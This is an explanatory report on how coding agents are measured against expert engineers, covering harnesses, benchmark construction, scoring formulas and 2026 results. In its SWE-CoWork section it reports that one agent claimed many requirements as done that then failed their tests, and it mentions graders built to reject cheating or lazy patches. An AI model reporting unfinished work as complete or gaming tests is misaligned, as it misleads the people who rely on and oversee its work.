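# Capability gaps between language-model agents and expert software engineers, and how to measure them

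## What is compared when an agent is measured against an expert

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands in a software project. The people who build, buy or oversee such agents want to know how far the agents' work falls short of an expert engineer's, if it does. The gap is that difference on the same tasks, by a stated measure. A figure for the gap means little unless the reader knows what stood in for the expert and what conditions the agent worked under.

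### How an agent changes a codebase

The work starts from a request in ordinary language, such as a bug report, and a repository, the folder that holds a project's source files and their history. The model acts on the files only by writing commands, such as a search for a function's name. A surrounding program runs each command and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. The model then opens a file, changes some lines, runs the code, reads the error message and changes the lines again, until it reports that it has finished or hits a limit. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) describes a setup in which a Qwen model could issue commands and file edits for up to 100 steps inside a container, an isolated environment where mistakes can't harm anything outside.

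The program surrounding the model is called the harness, or scaffold. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), the harness's functions include choosing what text to give the model, running tools, parsing the model's output, retrying after errors, summarising conversations that grow too long, and determining when to stop. An agent is therefore a model plus a harness, and the same model can run in many harnesses.

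The output is a patch, a list of lines to delete and add, which anyone with a copy of the codebase can apply in one step. The project's test suite is a collection of small programs that each run a piece of the code on a known input and check the output. Benchmarks rely mainly on fail-to-pass tests, which fail before the required change and pass after a correct one, together with older tests that should still pass. A profiler measures how much of a program's running time each function takes, which shows an engineer the bottleneck, the part that takes the most time. In code review, another engineer, usually one responsible for the codebase, reads the patch before it is merged and may ask for changes or reject it. An agent can run tests and profilers many times while it works, but a reviewer's objection usually comes after the agent has stopped.

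A programming puzzle of the kind used in contests and early benchmarks requires one function, states everything needed to write it, and comes with tests that cover the whole job. In a codebase, a model also has to understand the project's structure, its dependencies and the feedback from tests, as *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) explains. The request seldom mentions the conventions that new code must follow, or the other parts of the program that rely on the old behaviour. Finding the right place to edit may be easier than working out these unstated requirements. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) assessed three agents against a checklist of what they should have settled before writing code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, covered 79.7% of the points about where to make the change, 64.5% of those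 about the approach, and 41.6% of those about constraints and validation, averaged over six models. The other two agents covered fewer of the points about where to make the change, and their coverage fell in the same order. An agent that misses a point may still write correct code, but the missed points suggest where to look for errors.

### Three stand-ins for the expert

To represent the expert, studies use a patch an expert wrote, the time skilled people needed, or the judgment of people who review the agent's code.

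Expert patches are easy to obtain because open-source projects keep every change they accept. Researchers take one, restore the repository to its state before the patch, give the agent the original problem and compare the results. Often they only run the tests that came with the human change, but they can also compare the patches themselves. On solved tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in open-source Python projects, *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports that patches from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.82 times as many lines as the developers' patches, while those from Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had 1.36 times as many. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark built on the software that serves language models to users, counts the lines, files and functions that an agent's patch omits or adds relative to the merged one, and treats these counts only as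 coarse indicators. That caution seems right, because a merged patch is one solution that satisfied one project at one time. A shorter patch may be better, and on a task about speed an agent's patch can outperform the merged one.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation nonprofit METR, measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people with relevant expertise. It relates those times to agents' success rates to give each agent a time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. One METR task, speeding up a Python tool for testing trades by writing custom code for graphics processors, takes human programmers about eight hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The score does not include the agent's own running time or the quality of its solution beyond what the task requires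 for success.

Expert reviewers can catch faults that tests miss. For *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026), an active maintainer of LLVM, a widely used toolkit for building compilers, reviewed every agent patch that had passed the tests. Six of the ten pairings of agent and model had no valid patches for medium-difficulty bugs after this review. LLVM's tests typically capture a bug's symptoms, so a patch can pass them and still leave the compiler incorrect. One maintainer's standards are a narrow basis for a general figure, but tests alone would have overstated how well these agents performed.

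### One task and two agents

An invented example shows how the references can give different results. A shop's software takes 60 seconds to build its nightly sales report. Fetching customer records from the database one at a time takes 48 seconds, formatting dates and prices takes 10, and everything else takes 2. The task is to speed up the report without changing its contents. The expert runs a profiler and replaces the thousands of separate fetches with a single query that takes 3 seconds. This cuts the total to 15 seconds, a speed-up of 60/15, or 4.0. Skilled engineers new to the project need about four hours for the job.

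Agent A opens the formatting code, finds it clumsy and cuts its running time from 10 seconds to 1. The report now takes 51 seconds instead of 60, a speed-up of about 1.18. The speed-up ratio (the agent's speed-up divided by the expert's) is 0.29. Even if formatting took no time at all, the report would still take 50 seconds, so work on the formatting alone cannot give a speed-up above 1.2. The patch is short and clean, every test passes, and a reviewer would probably accept it. Agent A gets full credit for a four-hour task if the benchmark requires the same contents at least 10% faster, but no credit if it requires them twice as fast.

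Agent B finds the slow fetches, and its code matches the expert's running time of 15 seconds, a ratio of 1.0. But it builds the query by pasting customer names into a database command, so anyone who registers under a carefully chosen name can run their own commands. The tests pass because they contain only ordinary names, but the reviewer rejects the patch. Agent A's patch would pass review even though it runs far slower than the expert's, so running time and review rank the two agents differently.

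### Shortfalls with causes outside the model

Agent A's miss might mean that the model reasons badly about performance, or that the harness had no profiler. Strictly speaking, a capability gap is the part of a shortfall that remains when the agent has a working harness, enough budget, the context that the human had, and a request clear enough to act on.

A badly fitted harness alone can produce a large gap. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison in which one harness's score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% when a complete adapter to the benchmark replaced a bare-bones one. Small mismatches can also lower scores. In the tests for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), two harnesses gave the agent a different copy of Node, the program that runs JavaScript, than the grader used. As a result, 13 attempts failed because the grader crashed after the agent rebuilt a component.

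The differences look smaller between harnesses that all work. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that the same model's pass rates differed by at most 8 points, although the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per solved task differed by up to 40 times. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which tested three models in three harnesses, the task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. However, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The choice of harness probably matters little on average but a good deal for particular pairings of model and harness. A lead of three or four points is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another if each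 ran in its own harness. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, recommends that leaderboards require every submission to state the model, the harness version, the environment and the dataset version.

Budgets limit the tokens, steps or minutes an agent can use, and the context window limits how much text the model can take in at once. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) ran a model on 169 tasks with a tight window of 20,480 tokens. It solved 43 when given the full conversation in time order. The same model solved 72 when the harness shortened older tool output as the window filled and intervened when work was repeated or stalled. An evaluator who saw only the first result would have attributed 29 too many failures to the model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes routinely checking after the runs whether each model had enough tokens.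 But a larger allowance does not always help. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the median failed attempt wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful one, so those agents did not fail by giving up early.

Missing context is harder to see because it is often knowledge that people remember but haven't written down. A high-context engineer works on the codebase daily and remembers why the code looks the way it does, while a low-context engineer is skilled but new to it. METR bases its task times on low-context people, whom it likens to new hires or freelance contractors, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. It warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do eight hours of a high-context professional's work. Expert patches often come from high-context engineers, so when an agent given only a bug report falls short of such a patch, part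 of the gap may be due to knowledge it wasn't given.

Vague requests cause similar problems. *ClarEval* (2026) found that when agents had a single turn, their most common failure was to pick a likely meaning and carry on. For example, an agent asked to "clean up" data may simply delete every incomplete row. An engineer would ask the client what they meant. An agent that could ask but guesses anyway has a capability gap, but if the harness gives it no way to ask, the fault lies with the setup. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tries to separate these two cases by letting agents question a simulated client before they build anything, and by scoring their understanding of the requirements separately from the software they deliver. However, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions, partly because the extra answers filled the context with irrelevant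 material.

### The best expert and the typical engineer

"Below expert level" can mean below the best person the researchers could find, or below an ordinary competent engineer. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in machine-learning research, sets a high standard. It recruited 24 specialists, many of them recently at leading laboratories, and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours. At least two attempted each task under the same budgets, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. METR instead averages over the successful attempts of contractors with about five years' experience.

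Comparing an agent with the best of several expert attempts sets a higher standard than comparing it with a typical one. Suppose an agent is as good as the experts, so that on any task its result and those of *n* experts are equally likely to be the best. The agent then beats all *n* experts with probability 1/(*n* + 1), which is one in three against two experts and one in six against five. An agent can therefore lose most of its comparisons with the best expert even if it is as good as the typical one.

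Averaging is also biased, because typical engineers sometimes fail and METR's average leaves out those failures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the agents' time horizons with failed human attempts included, and they rose by 28–47%. Readers can allow for such choices only if they know about them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI, requires a report to state how many people took part and how the evaluators recruited them. The report must also give the field and the education or experience of anyone it calls an expert. Software studies could adopt the same rule with almost no extra work.

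### Where agents stood in late 2026

By November 2026 agents did very well on tasks whose answers a machine can check. The strongest model in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* resolved nearly nine in ten tasks on SWE-bench Verified, and METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported fast progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* places the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking suits reinforcement learning, the training method that rewards a model for good results. Agents lagged on work that needs judgement without quick feedback. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, although the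 newest models had moved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on that kind of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI handled most checks on training runs but failed about three quarters of the complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model for its users. Engineers can test and time inference software too, so ease of checking is probably not the whole explanation.

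## Choosing tasks from real codebases

To measure a gap, an evaluator needs tasks that an expert could do under the same conditions as the agent, and a way to check the results. Evaluators can get such tasks from real codebases in four ways: mining changes that public projects have merged, paying engineers to write new tasks, licensing private code from companies, or simulating a company around a repository. The choice affects the cost, the realism and how much the agent has to find out for itself.

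### Mining merged changes

SWE-bench set the pattern for mining tasks from real codebases. Its builders searched GitHub for issues that developers had already resolved. Each task consists of the issue's text, the repository just before the fix, and hidden fail-to-pass tests (*Diversity Empowers Intelligence*, 2024). The original set had 2,294 tasks from twelve Python projects, and SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that people screened (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, 2026). *The End of Code Review* (2026) reports that GPT-4 resolved about 1.7% of the original tasks, and that by late 2025 the top agents resolved more than 70% of the Verified ones.

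Mining tasks from past code changes takes little effort, and each task is based on a change somebody wanted. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) automated the whole process and released 32,079 tasks from 3,617 repositories, with no manual verification. The same approach can collect changes that made code faster. But the fixes are public, so models may have trained on them, and the tests were not written to grade other people's solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives flawed tests and contamination as reasons for dropping that benchmark.

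Mined tasks also tend to be small, because each usually comes from a single merged change. *FeatureBench* builds larger tasks by tracing the code that a project's tests depend on, which can identify features that developers built over several merged changes. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, completed 11.0% of these tasks, compared with 74.4% of those in SWE-bench.

Another weakness is that a test may need a constant's name, a file path or an exact message that the request never gives, because the people who wrote the issue and the tests weren't writing an exam. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, audited the SWE-Milestone benchmark and found that 25 of its 98 milestones had a test that depended on a name or path the agent could neither read nor infer. Parts of the code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable parts without one. Across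 four other benchmarks, the problem affected a third or more of the tasks where the request came from release notes or a model's summary, but almost none where people had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests. An evaluator who overlooks this will mistake some of these failures for a lack of skill, when the agent lacked only the names that the expert had chosen.

### Paying engineers to write tasks

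When an engineer writes a task specially for a benchmark, there is no published solution for a model to remember, and the engineer can match the tests to the request. ExpertCrowd-SWE, which the freelance network Toptal released in November 2026, has 100 such tasks from 87 open-source projects in 11 languages. The engineers worked from recent versions of projects they knew and had to solve each task themselves. The median request is 148 words long, while the median reference solution adds or removes 471 lines. Requests had to explain what was wanted, but not how to do it. The engineers could make a task hard by relying on conventions that a careful reader would find in the code, but not on facts missing from the repository.

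Each task has its own grader, with a median of ten weighted criteria. Most are automatic checks that use the software's public interface, so a correct solution with a different design can still get full marks. Some criteria are blockers: failing one caps the score, for example at 0.60. Fourteen tasks also have gates, conditions such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, and failing a gate brings the score to zero. If *cᵢ* is the score on criterion *i*, *wᵢ* its weight and *κ* the cap, a run earns

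- 0 if any gate fails;
- the smaller of Σ*wᵢcᵢ* and *κ* if the gates hold but a blocker fails;
- Σ*wᵢcᵢ* otherwise.

A patch that meets criteria worth 0.85 but fails a blocker with a cap of 0.60 therefore scores 0.60.

Each task's grader had to give the reference solution a score of exactly 1, and had to give 0 to both the untouched repository and a change that only added comments. Nearly half the tasks also came with control patches, for which the right verdict was known in advance. In 35 tasks the grader had to accept a different valid solution, in 30 it had to reject a patch that cheated, and in 42 it had to give a lazy patch a low score. Other benchmarks could usefully copy this practice. However, 65 tasks had no alternative solution to test the grader with, so their graders might reject some correct work.

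Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each task in October 2026, all in one platform's harness.

| Model | Mean score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once in five runs | Tasks with full credit in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
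| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

The difference between the top two could easily be due to chance, because the 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5's lead runs from −1.4 to +9.7 points. The lead also depends on the researchers' decision to discard and rerun attempts that hit the limit on steps or output. Claude Opus 5.5 made 27 of these attempts and GPT-6 Astra made none. If those 27 had counted as zeros, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored about 64%, the same as GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent, with full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

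Most of the uncertainty came from the choice of tasks. The 95% intervals were 3.3 to 5.5 points either way when they accounted for sampling different tasks, but only 0.4 to 1.9 points when they accounted just for rerunning the agents. With a fixed budget, adding tasks usually reduces uncertainty more than adding runs.

### Why a score on hard tasks is not a success rate

Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final 100 tasks because they were difficult for current frontier models, but did not state a cut-off. Readers therefore cannot treat Claude Opus 5.5's 67.3% as the share of ordinary engineering work it can do.

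Suppose engineers write 400 tasks and an agent reliably completes 320 of them, or 80%. If the organisers keep only the 100 hardest, including all 80 that the agent fails, the agent's score drops to 20%. If they keep the 200 hardest, it scores 60%. The agent is equally good in all three cases. Even the full pool may not represent everyday work, because task authors were encouraged to combine two kinds of work in each task, such as performance and error handling. Tasks with only one kind were usually too easy.

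Selection can also distort comparisons between models. A model sometimes fails a task through bad luck, and a filter based on its failures will keep some of those tasks. Models that weren't used in the filtering don't have this handicap, so a new model's improvement over the one that was used may look larger than it is.

Hard tasks are still useful for telling strong models apart. Four of the seven models scored within 0.9 points of one another on DeepSWE, another benchmark of specially written tasks, but their scores spanned 34.8 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Partial credit and differences in harness may explain some of that spread. For estimating a success rate, it is better to use a random sample of the work in question, such as every tenth ticket that a team closed last quarter.

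### Licensing private code

Private code offers real business problems whose solutions aren't on the public internet. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks from production codebases that the company licensed from other businesses. In a study published in September, the company ran eight models eight times on each task, each model in a harness such as Claude Code or Codex CLI. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of its 80 attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 33.8% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.2%.

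In one task, a billing service sends every invoice without tax. The request explains in under 200 words that some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some want an outside tax service to calculate the tax from the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax, whatever the business's setting.

Suppose a non-exempt customer buys goods priced at $1,000. A business with its own rate of 8% should charge $1,080. For a business that uses the tax service, the agent's code must send the service both addresses, the priced items and the product category. If the service returns a rate of 6%, the invoice should total $1,060. An agent might add the exemption only to the code that handles businesses' own rates. The first business would then charge exempt customers the right amount, but the second would charge them $60 too much.

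The code must do more than calculate the tax. If the tax service refuses an address, the code must report the problem and still issue the invoice, which ordinary error handling might prevent. It must query either the tax service's test system or its live one, depending on the business's account. Once the invoice is settled, the code must file the sale with the tax service. Invoices between European parties need both sides' VAT registrations. The agent has to search the code to learn where the service keeps exemptions, categories and account types. Three tax settings, two account types and exempt or non-exempt customers alone make twelve combinations. A patch that mishandles one of them gets no credit if a test covers that combination.

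Ten tasks are too few for a precise score. Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by four runs out of 80. The 95% interval around 38.8% would be about 11 points either way if all ten tasks were equally hard, and about 30 if the model always solved some tasks and always failed the others. The true width is probably in between, so the ranking of the top few models could well change with ten different tasks. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, GPT-6 Astra was 17 points ahead of Fable 5.1, though the harnesses also differed.

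Specific Labs also has a commercial interest in the result, since low scores make its licensed code look valuable. Its results table has no human scores or working times, so it can't show how far the agents fall short of the engineers who normally do this work. Turing's *SDLC Benchmark & RL*, which also uses private code, describes tasks that resemble 10 to 20 hours of work by senior practitioners and checks the results against human solutions. Outsiders can seldom inspect private code and tests, so they have to trust the seller's grading more than they would with a public benchmark.

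### Simulating a company

In many companies no single document contains all the requirements, and part of the job is to find out what colleagues want. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) was an early attempt to reproduce this. It was set in a fictional software startup where language models played the colleagues and the agent could message them.

Lei, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CoWork*, built 101 assignments in 101 real repositories and gave the agent 26 simulated colleagues, each of whom knows only some of the relevant information. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, the agent starts with a handoff note of a little over 200 words and has an eight-hour working day to question colleagues, search documents and old chats, resolve contradictions, write the code and hand it over. The important requirements are spread over six colleagues on average,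 and the average reference solution adds almost 3,000 lines.

The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests. They completed only 8 and 7 of the 101 assignments, respectively, because an assignment counts as complete only if every test passes. If an assignment has ten requirements and an agent has a 63% chance of meeting each, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only about 1% of the time (0.63¹⁰). To complete half of such assignments, it would need a chance of about 93% on each requirement. This is only a rough guide, because real failures tend to cluster.

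#### How much of the shortfall is coding

To see how much the missing requirements mattered, Lei, Xuan and colleagues gave two models the complete requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra's share of tests passed rose by about 16 points, to nearly 79%. It had been failing about 37% of the tests, so missing requirements account for roughly 43% of that shortfall, and the other 57% remained even with the full requirements. Claude Opus 5.5's ordinary runs suggest a similar split. Cornelißen reports that, of the failed tests the researchers could link to a requirement, 56% failed in the implementation even though the agent knew the requirement.

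Full requirements alone did not increase the number of completed assignments, which is a stricter measure, probably because the agent still failed to build some part of almost every assignment correctly.

Some of the remaining gap comes from poor tracking and checking rather than an inability to write the code. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped with part of the assignment unfinished in 49 runs, and 255 of the 826 requirements it reported as done failed their tests. It had similar trouble gathering requirements. It sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. It never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait.

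These figures have some limitations. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played all the colleagues, and real people might volunteer more information or reply less patiently. Another model classified Claude Opus 5.5's behaviour. A new employee might also struggle to write 3,000 lines in eight hours, so the low completion rate doesn't establish a capability gap without a human result for comparison.

Agents can score well in a simulated company even under strict scoring. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested agents on 56 simulated nine-hour days of general company work, each with 15 colleagues. A day counted as solved only if the agent met every responsibility and did nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days, but 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. The best recent agents can therefore coordinate with simulated colleagues for a whole simulated day. This fits the finding that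 much of the difficulty in SWE-CoWork comes from building large changes without leaving anything out.

#### Partial credit or full completion

The same contrast appears in other benchmarks. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% on average but earned full credit in only 26.6% of its runs. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar result from the payments company Stripe, which tested agents on payment integrations. The agents averaged 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every check.

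It makes sense to report both full completion and partial credit. Full completion is the better measure for a manager who wants to hand over a ticket without checking the result, while partial credit is better for comparing weak models. Four models on ExpertCrowd-SWE earned full credit in 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, which hardly separates them, but their average scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%. However, partial credit can hide that the missing part is the one that matters, and the score depends on weights that somebody had to choose. Full completion is more sensitive to faulty tests. If 1% of tests are wrong and each assignment has 50, about 39% of assignments will contain at least one wrong test.

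### Deciding how much to tell the agent

Benchmark requests are usually much more detailed than the ones people type at work. Lee (2026), in *RealSWE* (a different benchmark from Specific Labs' Real-SWE), found that 88% of real prompts only described the problem, with little or no context, compared with 7% of the problems in two SWE-bench versions. When Lee gave seven models several versions of the same tasks, realistic requests lowered resolution rates by 6.4 points on average. Including the desired behaviour and the reason for the change made a significant difference, but steps for reproducing the problem had no measurable benefit, and casual wording had little effect.

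Short requests test skills that precise requests do not. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes two tasks from CursorBench, a benchmark that the code-editor company Cursor built for its own use. One consists of an error trace and the single word "fix". In the other, the user blames the wrong module, which tests whether the agent will challenge them. An agent could do badly on both and still be excellent at implementing someone else's finished design.

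An evaluator can decide how much to include as follows.

1. Write down the claim that the score should support. To show that an agent can implement a settled design, give it the whole design. To show that it can take over a ticket, give it the ticket as an engineer would receive it.

2. List every behaviour that the tests check, and note where the agent could learn about it: in the request, in the code, from a colleague or nowhere. In the tax task, the request explains the three tax settings, but the agent has to look in the code to find where the service stores exemptions.

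3. Deal with everything marked "nowhere". Add the fact to the request, or change the test to accept any reasonable choice. If a test needs an exact name, the agent has to be able to find that name. When Ding withheld a single hidden name from reference solutions, the tests no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases, so even the expert's work would have failed.

4. Decide whether the agent can ask questions. *TOM-SWE* (2025) turns precise SWE-bench issues into vague instructions and supplies a simulated user who can answer. If nobody can answer, tell the agent so. The prompt in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) does this and asks for "reasonable engineering judgment" where the task is ambiguous. The tests then have to accept more than one reasonable interpretation.

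5. Run a short and a full version of each task, with the same repository, tests and budget. The difference in scores estimates how much the agent loses when it has to work out or ask for the requirements. Its remaining failures on the full version are mostly problems with building and checking the code, provided that the tests are sound.

6. Give the human engineers the same version as the agent, with the same chance to ask questions, and publish the wording alongside the scores.

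## Scoring a speed-up against the expert's patch

Vague requests are much less of a problem when the task is to make working code faster. The program's existing behaviour defines what is correct, and the request can be a script that takes too long to run. In *GSO*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) treat such a script as a precise specification, unlike the often ambiguous text of a GitHub issue.

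Speed-up has no natural maximum, so it can still measure progress if agents overtake people, whereas a patch either fixes a bug or doesn't. Expert results are available for comparison because open-source projects merge many changes whose main purpose is speed. Timing the expert's version and the agent's on the same computer removes most of the effect of the hardware. Shetty and colleagues found that raw speed-ups could differ a lot among three machines, but the share of tasks on which an agent matched the expert did not change.

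### From a slow workload to a timed patch

*SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a task from pandas, a Python library for tabular data. pandas can store a column in a compact format called Arrow. When a program compares such a column with a value, the result is a column of true and false values, with gaps where data are missing. If there were gaps, the old code first converted every entry to a general-purpose Python object, which is slow.

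The agent starts with the repository as it stood before the expert's change, and a short script. One function in the script performs the slow operation, and the rest prepares the data, runs that function repeatedly and prints the mean time. The agent must speed up the library without editing the script's slow function, and every test that passed before must still pass. The prompt includes the command for running a test file but doesn't identify the relevant files. The agent has 100 actions and three hours to find the cause, change the code, time the script again and run whichever tests seem relevant.

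The harness then applies the agent's patch and runs the existing tests that exercise the code the expert changed. It also times the workload, starting a new process for each repetition so that results cached during one run can't speed up the next.

The expert filled the gaps with a placeholder, converted the column in one fast step, and recorded separately where the gaps had been. This made the workload 20.5 times as fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, added a shortcut for columns without gaps but kept the slow conversion for columns with them. This made the workload 2.3 times as fast, so the model's speed-up ratio was 2.3/20.5, or about 0.11.

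The original running time cancels out of this ratio. If the workload took *T* at first, *E* after the expert's patch and *A* after the agent's, the ratio is (*T*/*A*)/(*T*/*E*), which equals *E*/*A*. A ratio of 0.11 therefore means the agent's version takes about nine times as long as the expert's.

That is different from the share of the expert's saving that the agent achieved. Suppose the pandas workload originally took 205 milliseconds. The expert's version takes 10 and the agent's takes 89, so the agent saved 116 of the 195 milliseconds that the expert saved, or 59%. For a company that runs this operation all day on rented computers, 0.11 is the more useful figure, because the agent's version needs about nine times as much computing time as the expert's. Someone who runs it once a week would hardly notice the difference.

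### How GSO counts successes

GSO, first released in May 2025, has 102 tasks from 10 codebases, with 70 of them from NumPy and pandas. To find the tasks, Shetty and colleagues used a language model to pick out past changes that seemed to be about speed and to write performance tests for them. They ran the tests on the code before and after each change, kept the changes with large gains on several tests, and reviewed those by hand. About 60% of the tasks need edits in languages other than Python, such as C. The median expert patch changes 108 lines, compared with 6 in SWE-bench Verified.

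The agent sees one performance test, but the harness runs all the tests for the task. The prompt, which Epoch AI's *GSO* reproduces, warns against tuning the code to the inputs in the visible test. The prompt includes no target speed, so the agent has to decide when the code is fast enough.

The performance tests also check that the program still gives the same results. One test replaces common words in the lines of a book and in 1,000 random strings, then compares the size of the result and its first five entries with the reference. That test would not detect a mistake that affected only later entries, so "correct" means that the outputs the tests compared matched the reference.

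For each test, the harness divides the running time with the expert's patch by the running time with the agent's. GSO combines these ratios with a harmonic mean, which is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

*S* = *n* / (1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂ + … + 1/*rₙ*)

Shetty and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because it keeps a large gain on one test from hiding a slowdown on another. If a patch makes one test 1,000 times as fast and another ten times as slow, the geometric mean of 1,000 and 0.1 is 10, a tenfold speed-up, while the harmonic mean is about 0.2, a fivefold slowdown.

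An attempt succeeds if *S* is at least 0.95 and the results are correct; otherwise it fails. Opt@K is the share of tasks on which at least one of *K* attempts succeeds.

Opt@1 most closely matches the situation of an engineer who submits one patch. A larger *K* suits a team that can run many attempts and keep the best one, which is fairly practical here because a script can time them all. Opt@1 and Opt@*K* aren't interchangeable, even with the same total step limit. In the original experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded on 8.8% of tasks with eight attempts of up to 50 steps each, but on 2.0% with a single attempt of up to 400 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figures were 11.8% and 5.0%.

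An evaluator can also vary the threshold. At zero, any patch that preserves the program's behaviour counts, and Claude 4.0 succeeded on 70% of the tasks. It succeeded on fewer than 5% at 0.95, where a patch must come close to the expert's speed.

### How SWE-fficiency scores each task

*SWE-Perf* (2025) was an early attempt at the same kind of measurement, with 140 tasks from real repositories. According to Ma and colleagues, it used the projects' unit tests to measure speed as well as correctness, and it specified which functions agents should optimise. Both choices make the tasks less like real performance work. Developers usually keep unit tests short, so they may not include the slow operations that users complain about. And an agent that knows which function to change doesn't have to find the bottleneck.

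SWE-fficiency uses separate scripts to measure speed. Its 498 tasks come from nine Python libraries, including NumPy, pandas and scikit-learn. Ma and colleagues searched 96,457 merged changes for words such as "speedup" and "faster". They dropped any change that altered the tests, since new tests usually mean new behaviour. SWE-bench requires new tests, so the two benchmarks have no tasks in common.

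The researchers also required a working installation and at least one existing test that ran the changed code, which left 1,041 changes. They spent about 200 hours in total writing a workload for each change, preferably from the script the original engineer had used to demonstrate the gain. They kept the 498 changes that saved more than twice the standard deviation of the new running times. The median task has 7,723 tests that run the code the expert changed, so they check correctness much more broadly than a few assertions about the output would.

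The overall score is the harmonic mean of the speed-up ratios across all tasks. If a patch is empty or fails a test, the agent's speed-up counts as 1, as if it had changed nothing, so the ratio for that task is 1 divided by the expert's speed-up.

This rule penalizes broken patches lightly on some tasks and heavily on others. A broken patch scores 0.8 if the expert made the code 1.25 times as fast, but 0.05 if the expert made it 20 times as fast. It also scores slightly more than a correct patch that makes the program a little slower. The score therefore shows little about how often an agent breaks code, so readers also need the failure rate. Ma and colleagues report that 9% of Claude Opus 4.5's patches failed tests, compared with 18% of GPT-5's.

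A few extreme tasks can also dominate the average. The largest expert speed-up in the dataset is about 249,000-fold. Under the basic rule, failing this task adds about 249,000 to the sum of reciprocals, so an agent that failed it could not score more than about 0.002 overall, however well it did on the others. The later version of the paper reduces this effect with a floor of 0.001 on each ratio. But an agent at the floor on one task still scores only about 0.33 overall if it matches the expert on the other 497.

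Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.041 in an earlier version of the paper and 0.116 in the later one, although in both versions it failed tests on 19% of tasks and beat the expert on 33%. The change in scoring probably explains the difference. Anyone comparing models on SWE-fficiency should check that the scores come from the same version.

### Choosing a summary

The choice of summary can change an agent's score substantially. In an invented example, an agent gets speed-up ratios of 0.5, 0.11 and 1.1 on three tasks. The arithmetic mean is 0.57, the harmonic mean is 0.25, and one of the three tasks meets GSO's 95% threshold. The table shows how each summary changes when the agent improves on a single task.

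| Change | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Tasks at 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.11 rises to 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.5 rises to 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 2 of 3 |
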